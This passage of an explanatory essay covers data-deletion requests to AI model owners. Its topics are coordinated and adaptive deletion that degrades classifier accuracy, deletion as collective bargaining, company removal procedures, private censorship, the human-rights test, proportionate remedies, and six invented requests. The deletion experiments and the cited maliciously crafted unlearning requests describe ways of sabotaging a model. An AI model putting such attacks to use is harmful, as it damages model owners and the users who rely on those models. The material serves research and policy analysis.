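They call requesters adaptive if they can see how the model changes after each deletion before choosing the next. Nonadaptive requesters see only the original model and fix the whole order in advance. Individual requesters each decide from their own data and the model, while collective requesters can also use knowledge of everyone else's data. The value of either advantage is a ratio:

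gap = greatest expected damage with the advantage / greatest expected damage without it.

Damage is the rise in the model's error rate after a fixed number of deletions. Cianfarani and Cohen look for the learning task that maximizes the ratio.

They prove that the gap for coordination is at least 1.5, whether or not the requesters can react to updates. The proof uses the example with two kinds of case, in which coordination raised the expected error by 50%.

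Reacting to model updates helps requesters who act separately, but the proven gap is only about 1.06. The example behind that figure has three kinds of case. After deleting one kind, the requesters know how many deletions they have left and can choose the next kind accordingly. If the owner retrains from scratch, reacting doesn't help the best coordinated requesters, because they can work out the most damaging set of deletions at the start. Nobody has yet proved how large the other gaps can get.

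Cianfarani and Cohen also trained image classifiers on 25,000 small pictures and deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000. The original model's accuracy was about 88 percent, and it fell to 83.2 percent after random deletions and retraining. When they deleted the pictures that seemed to contribute most to accuracy, it fell to 81.6 percent, and when they recalculated those contributions as they went, it fell to 62.7 percent.

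This last result is consistent with the proof that reacting doesn't help coordinated requesters, because the proof concerns the best possible choice of deletions. Ranking pictures by their contribution is only a shortcut, and it apparently works much better with fresh information.

Deleting pictures for more ordinary reasons lowered accuracy about as much as deleting random ones, even when the requesters could react to updates. The researchers imagined people who ask for deletion because the model is confidently right about them, or because an attacker could tell that their data was used. With SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, the model also lost little or no accuracy in most tests, though SCRUB may have removed less.

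The experiments used one kind of model and one set of pictures, and requesters needed to delete 36 percent of the data to have these effects. The experiments also assumed that the owner wouldn't replace the deleted data. A chatbot's owner has far more data, and few groups could delete a third of it. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that maliciously crafted requests can ruin an image model's accuracy.

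### Deletion as collective bargaining

Cianfarani and Cohen connect coordinated deletion to the "data strike", in which people withhold their data from a technology company to pressure it. One novelist has almost no bargaining power, because the model is nearly as good without her books. If every member of a romance writers' guild withdraws their books, the model's owner may have to offer them all a fair price. On this view, damage to the model is not a sign of abuse, just as lost production is not a sign of abuse in a factory strike.

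This is a good defense when each member's request would be valid by itself. If the novelist has a right to withdraw her books, she doesn't lose it by talking to other novelists first. A model's owner can respond as an employer might, by negotiating or finding other writers who will accept its terms.

A strike also hurts people outside the dispute, and readers who use the model would lose something if it became worse at writing romance. That harm gives both sides a reason to settle, but it doesn't justify forcing the writers to supply their work. The writers may have less legal protection than strikers, because American competition law generally exempts employees' unions but not associations of self-employed writers.

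The defense doesn't cover a hundred landlords who ask an owner to remove tenants' complaints about them. They are trying to withdraw what other people wrote, and acting together gives them no better claim than each had alone. It also doesn't cover people who choose their deletions to expose someone else's record or to make a medical model fail for a particular group of patients. A group may withdraw its own data to put pressure on an owner, as workers strike for a raise, but it may not use deletion to harm other people.

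## Who should decide a request, and by what test

If a hundred landlords ask a model's owner to remove tenants' complaints about them, someone has to recognize what they are doing and refuse. At present, that person usually works for the company that owns the model.

### What the companies offer now

Anyone can ask OpenAI to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's responses, even without an account. The company weighs nine factors, most of which resemble the delisting criteria. One important factor can outweigh several others.

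Anthropic recognizes European rights to erasure, correction and objection. It says it doesn't link its training data to individuals, which limits its ability to find the data it has about a particular person. People worried about one of Claude's responses can send Anthropic the prompt and a screenshot. Anthropic may refuse a request if the public has an interest in the information.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people in places with suitable privacy laws can object to the use of their data or ask Google to correct false personal data in Gemini's responses. They can start with the "Report legal issue" option below the response.

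Meta offers less. Its form for information from third parties, such as public websites, has one option, for people concerned about their details appearing in a model's response. Saltman, in *Stop Meta AI From Using Your Facebook Data*, quotes Meta's statement that it provides no way to "access, download, correct or delete" such information. Users can object to Meta's use of their own posts, but Meta may still train on a photograph or caption about them that someone else shared.

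These procedures mostly concern outputs. An objection may also affect what a company trains on next, as in the Irish complaint against OpenAI, but none of the four companies offers to change an existing model's parameters for one person.

OpenAI handles other requests separately. People who use its *Copyright disputes* form must declare under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. OpenAI may pass their details to whoever posted the material, so the form is better suited to a story that a user has shared than to a novel in the training data. People can also report unreliable websites, which OpenAI may then filter so that ChatGPT doesn't rely on them. Governments have their own portal for removal demands, where OpenAI accepts content requests from Brazilian authorities about the country's 2026 elections.

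### The owner as judge

The best argument for letting owners decide is the number of requests. According to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, denied fewer than 2 percent and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Many were probably routine requests from users about their own accounts, but no court could hear even a small fraction of them that quickly.

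An owner also has a stake in the result, because retraining costs money and wrongly refusing Susan usually costs nothing. If the request comes from a government that buys the owner's products, the owner may instead have an incentive to agree too readily.

Owners can also neglect complaints. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used a 13-year-old's account to report 20 harmful ChatGPT responses in September 2025. They received one reply in two weeks, and it didn't identify the report it was answering. The test used one account, and the reports weren't removal requests, but the result is a reason to let people complain to someone other than the owner.

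### Private censorship

Some people object that an owner who removes a subject from a model is a censor. Others reply that only governments can censor. At the other extreme, the literary theorist Stanley Fish saw censorship in nearly every restraint on speech, including the restraint people need to make themselves understood.

*Free Speech and Non-State Censors*, the opening chapter of J. P. Messina's book *Private Censorship*, defends a position between these. Messina defines censorship as trying to suppress expressive content because it is dangerous, threatens an orthodoxy or harms the censor's material interests. An editor who rejects an article for lack of space is therefore not censoring it. But CBS censored *The Good Fight* when it cut a song about Chinese censorship from the show to protect its business.

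By this definition, an owner that deletes badly written pages from its training data is editing. An owner that removes a pathogen protocol because it is dangerous is censoring, and so is one that removes accounts of a massacre to keep access to a market. Calling these decisions censorship doesn't show whether they are wrong, since Messina thinks censorship is sometimes justified, and more easily for private parties than for states. A state can imprison people, as the United States imprisoned Charles Schenck for a pamphlet against the First World War draft. A company has rights over what it publishes, and its customers can leave.

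Being able to leave protects customers less when a company is very large or when they don't know what has been removed from its model. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the European Union (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). This weaker protection is a good reason to make owners explain their decisions, but a poor justification for letting governments decide instead, because governments have stronger motives to suppress speech and more power to do it.

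### Regulators, courts and panels

A regulator can inspect a company's records, and people can complain to one without hiring a lawyer. In the EU, data protection regulators must also be independent of the government. But Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint was still pending after a year and eight months, and a regulator without that independence may pass on the government's wishes.

Regulators may be more useful for checking an owner's procedure than for deciding each request. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish reports. These duties may not cover answers that ChatGPT generates from its parameters without searching the web.

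Courts are better at settling disputed facts. If Dorian's accusers insist that he did commit fraud, a judge can make both sides produce evidence and can publish reasons for the decision, and the loser can appeal. But few people will sue over a phone number, and a ruling usually applies in only one country. In a lawsuit between a novelist and a model's owner, no one has to represent the users who would lose something if the novelist won.

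The best-known independent panel is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, and its members come from many countries. A similar panel could hear a historian's objection to a removal without answering to the government that demanded it. But Meta funds the board through a trust and decides which kinds of cases it can hear. In 2021 the board published about 20 decisions, after users had sent it more than a million appeals.

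A panel can also write criteria for others to apply. In 2014 Google appointed a council of outside experts, including Floridi, to advise it on delisting.

There are so many requests that it is hard to avoid letting the model's owner decide them first. Regulators can then take complaints and check samples of the owner's decisions, while courts decide disputes about facts and legal rights. A panel is most useful for requests from governments and public figures, where the owner's interests are most likely to distort its judgment.

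### The human-rights test

Whoever decides needs a test. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, allows a government to limit expression only if the limit passes three tests:

- a law sets the limit, clearly enough for people to know what it covers;
- the limit serves an aim on the treaty's list, which consists of other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health and public morals;
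- the limit is necessary and proportionate, so no milder measure would achieve the aim.

The treaty binds governments, not companies. But in 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, urged social media companies to adopt its standards, and Meta's Oversight Board uses them.

For a model, the third requirement usually favors suppression over removal, because a filter tied to a person's name restricts less and is easier to lift.

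The test is less helpful to people who object to the model holding their data. It starts from what speakers and readers would lose, so an objection like Susan's counts only if the law gives her a right that the company has to respect. It also fits some products badly. A company that makes a chatbot for young children may leave out war crimes without proving that the omission is necessary. The test is better suited to an outsider's request that the owner of a general-purpose model remove something for everyone.

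### Matching the remedy to the harm

Hutson and colleagues propose that the severity of a remedy should depend on the seriousness of the harm or data misuse. The mildest remedy is an output filter. A regulator or court could instead order the company to train the model further so that it is less likely to reproduce the data, retrain the affected part, or, in the worst cases, destroy the whole model. They recommend three considerations from the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend: how blameworthy the company was, how much the data contributed to the model, and whether a less drastic remedy would work.

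They also want proof of removal. An order should name the method, require tests before and after, and cover any later models derived from the original. Otherwise, a company could delete a model and keep selling a smaller one trained on the deleted model's outputs.

One of their suggestions fits the principle badly. They propose settlements that would encourage companies to prepare for removal by requiring them to remove someone's data if feasible and to delete the model if not. They concede, however, that current methods struggle with the largest models, so in Susan's case a company could have to delete a language model because it couldn't remove one phone number.

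A better fallback for her is a filter now and a deadline for training a model without the number. An expert at the meeting that Gray and Smith summarize said owners may increasingly update an old base model instead of training a new one, so without a deadline, "the next training run" might be years away.

The human-rights test is for deciding whether to restrict information at all, while Hutson and colleagues assume that someone has misused data and ask how much to do about it. Whoever decides a request therefore needs to apply the human-rights test first. Otherwise, a mild remedy can look reasonable even when the information should not be restricted at all.

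### Six requests

Suppose the owner of a closed, general-purpose chatbot receives six requests, all invented:

- Susan wants her phone number removed.
- A serving minister wants the model to lose accurate reports of a fraud conviction from 20 years ago.
- A novelist wants her book removed. The owner bought a copy and scanned it without asking her, and the model can recite a few pages.
- A biosecurity agency wants a laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen removed.
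- A health ministry wants every mention of the claim that vaccines cause autism deleted.
- A government wants the model to lose a massacre by its army, which survivors and court records document.

The table's second column shows how each request is judged under the view it appeals to, such as the personal-data view for Susan. Hutson and colleagues designed their approach for privacy law, and the last column extends it to the other requests.

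| Request | View behind the request | Output control | Human-rights test | Remedy matched to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Leave it out of the next model | Filter it now, then leave it out | Accept | Filter it now, then leave it out |
| Minister's conviction | Divided | Refuse | Refuse | None |
| Novel | Remove it | Block long passages | Block long passages | Block passages; pay if training was unlawful |
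| Pathogen protocol | Remove it if it adds enough risk | Filter it, except for trusted researchers | Filter it, if there is evidence of danger | Filter it, except for trusted researchers |
| Vaccine myth | Keep it and add the evidence | Keep it and correct it in answers | Refuse | Add the evidence |
| Massacre | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | None |

Susan's request causes little disagreement, because strangers lose almost nothing if the model can't give them her number. The remaining dispute is about the current model. Aslam and colleagues would say that a filter doesn't answer her objection to the model having the number, but retraining immediately for one number would be out of proportion to the harm.

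People who defend personal control disagree about the minister's request. Basu's argument about forgetting gives some support to anyone whose offense is 20 years old, but the minister's public role weighs against removal under the delisting criteria. Protecting a reputation is a legitimate aim under the treaty, but removal isn't necessary for it, because the model can give the date of the conviction and mention that the sentence is over. If the same person had never held office, a filter tied to their name would be easier to justify.

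The novel produces the deepest disagreement, because a filter can address a complaint that the model recites the book, but not a complaint that it was trained on the book without permission. The human-rights test can't settle whether the second complaint is valid, since it protects whatever rights authors have, and courts are still deciding whether those include a right over training. If courts decide that they do, leaving the book out of the next model would become a proportionate remedy.

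People who agree that the pathogen protocol is dangerous can still disagree about the remedy. A public safety advocate compares the harm prevented with the benefits lost. The human-rights test also requires a precise rule and the mildest measure that works. A rule covering "this protocol and close copies of it" could be precise enough, but one covering "dangerous biology" could not. The mildest measure that works is probably a filter with exceptions for trusted researchers if the model is closed, but it may be removing the protocol before release if the model is open-weight.

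Public health is a legitimate aim too, but deleting the vaccine claim fails the test because adding the evidence against it works better and removes nothing. The UN committee that interprets the treaty said in 2011 that governments may not impose a general ban on mistaken opinions. The ministry could more reasonably report websites that present the claim as true, so that the chatbot stops relying on them.

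The demand about the massacre fails under every view. The government might cite public order, which is on the treaty's list, but embarrassment about a documented crime is not a threat to order. The difficulty is who decides, because the government's own regulator and courts might approve the demand, and the owner might fear losing the country as a market.

Google says in *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021* that it checks whether local law authorizes a government's removal demand and tries to narrow the demand. This helps against officials who exceed their powers, but not against a law that forbids people to mention a massacre. A model's owner that refuses to obey such a law may have to leave the country. If it stays and complies, it does less damage by filtering mentions of the massacre only in that country, and telling users that it has withheld something,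 than by removing the massacre from the model's parameters, which would hide it from users everywhere.

### Notice, appeal and public reporting

OpenAI's users can appeal when the company acts against their content or account. Under its *Transparency & content moderation* policy, OpenAI may give reasons for the action, and it reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. In the EU, users can also take some disputes to an outside settlement body. People whose privacy requests fail can complain to a regulator.

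People who would object to a removal are in a worse position than the person who requested it. If OpenAI accepts the minister's request, the journalist who reported the conviction may never learn of it and so can't appeal. Telling the journalist would solve this, but it may expose the person who made the request. In 2020 Sweden's data protection authority ordered Google to stop telling website owners which of their pages it had delisted, because the owners could republish those pages at new addresses.

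A model's owner should tell publishers about removal requests from governments, companies and public figures, and hear the publishers' objections before deciding. For requests from private people, it can use a general notice like the one Google shows in Europe, which warns that some results may be missing. Google shows the notice for most searches for a name, so it doesn't reveal who has made a request.

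Appeals also require that removed material can be restored. An owner can start with a filter and wait for any appeal to end before changing the training data. Unless the material is illegal to possess, the owner should keep a secure copy in case the removal was a mistake.

Public reporting lets outsiders see patterns that no single appeal would reveal. Google's *Government requests to remove content* gives totals for every six months, including court orders directed at someone else that governments send to Google. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company received no orders from member states that year. That figure covers only legally binding orders, so it doesn't show whether officials made informal requests. The headline government figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page instead cover requests for user data, of which the company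 received 794 in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's total for deletion requests is also hard to interpret, because it combines requests from people deleting their own data with requests from people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out information about them. Google's breakdown of delisting requests showed that politicians succeeded much less often than minors. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same comparison for ChatGPT. An owner would have to publish, for each kind of requester, how many requests it received, on what grounds, and how many it granted. It should also report whether it changed the training data, the parameters or only the outputs. It can do this without listing the documents it removed.
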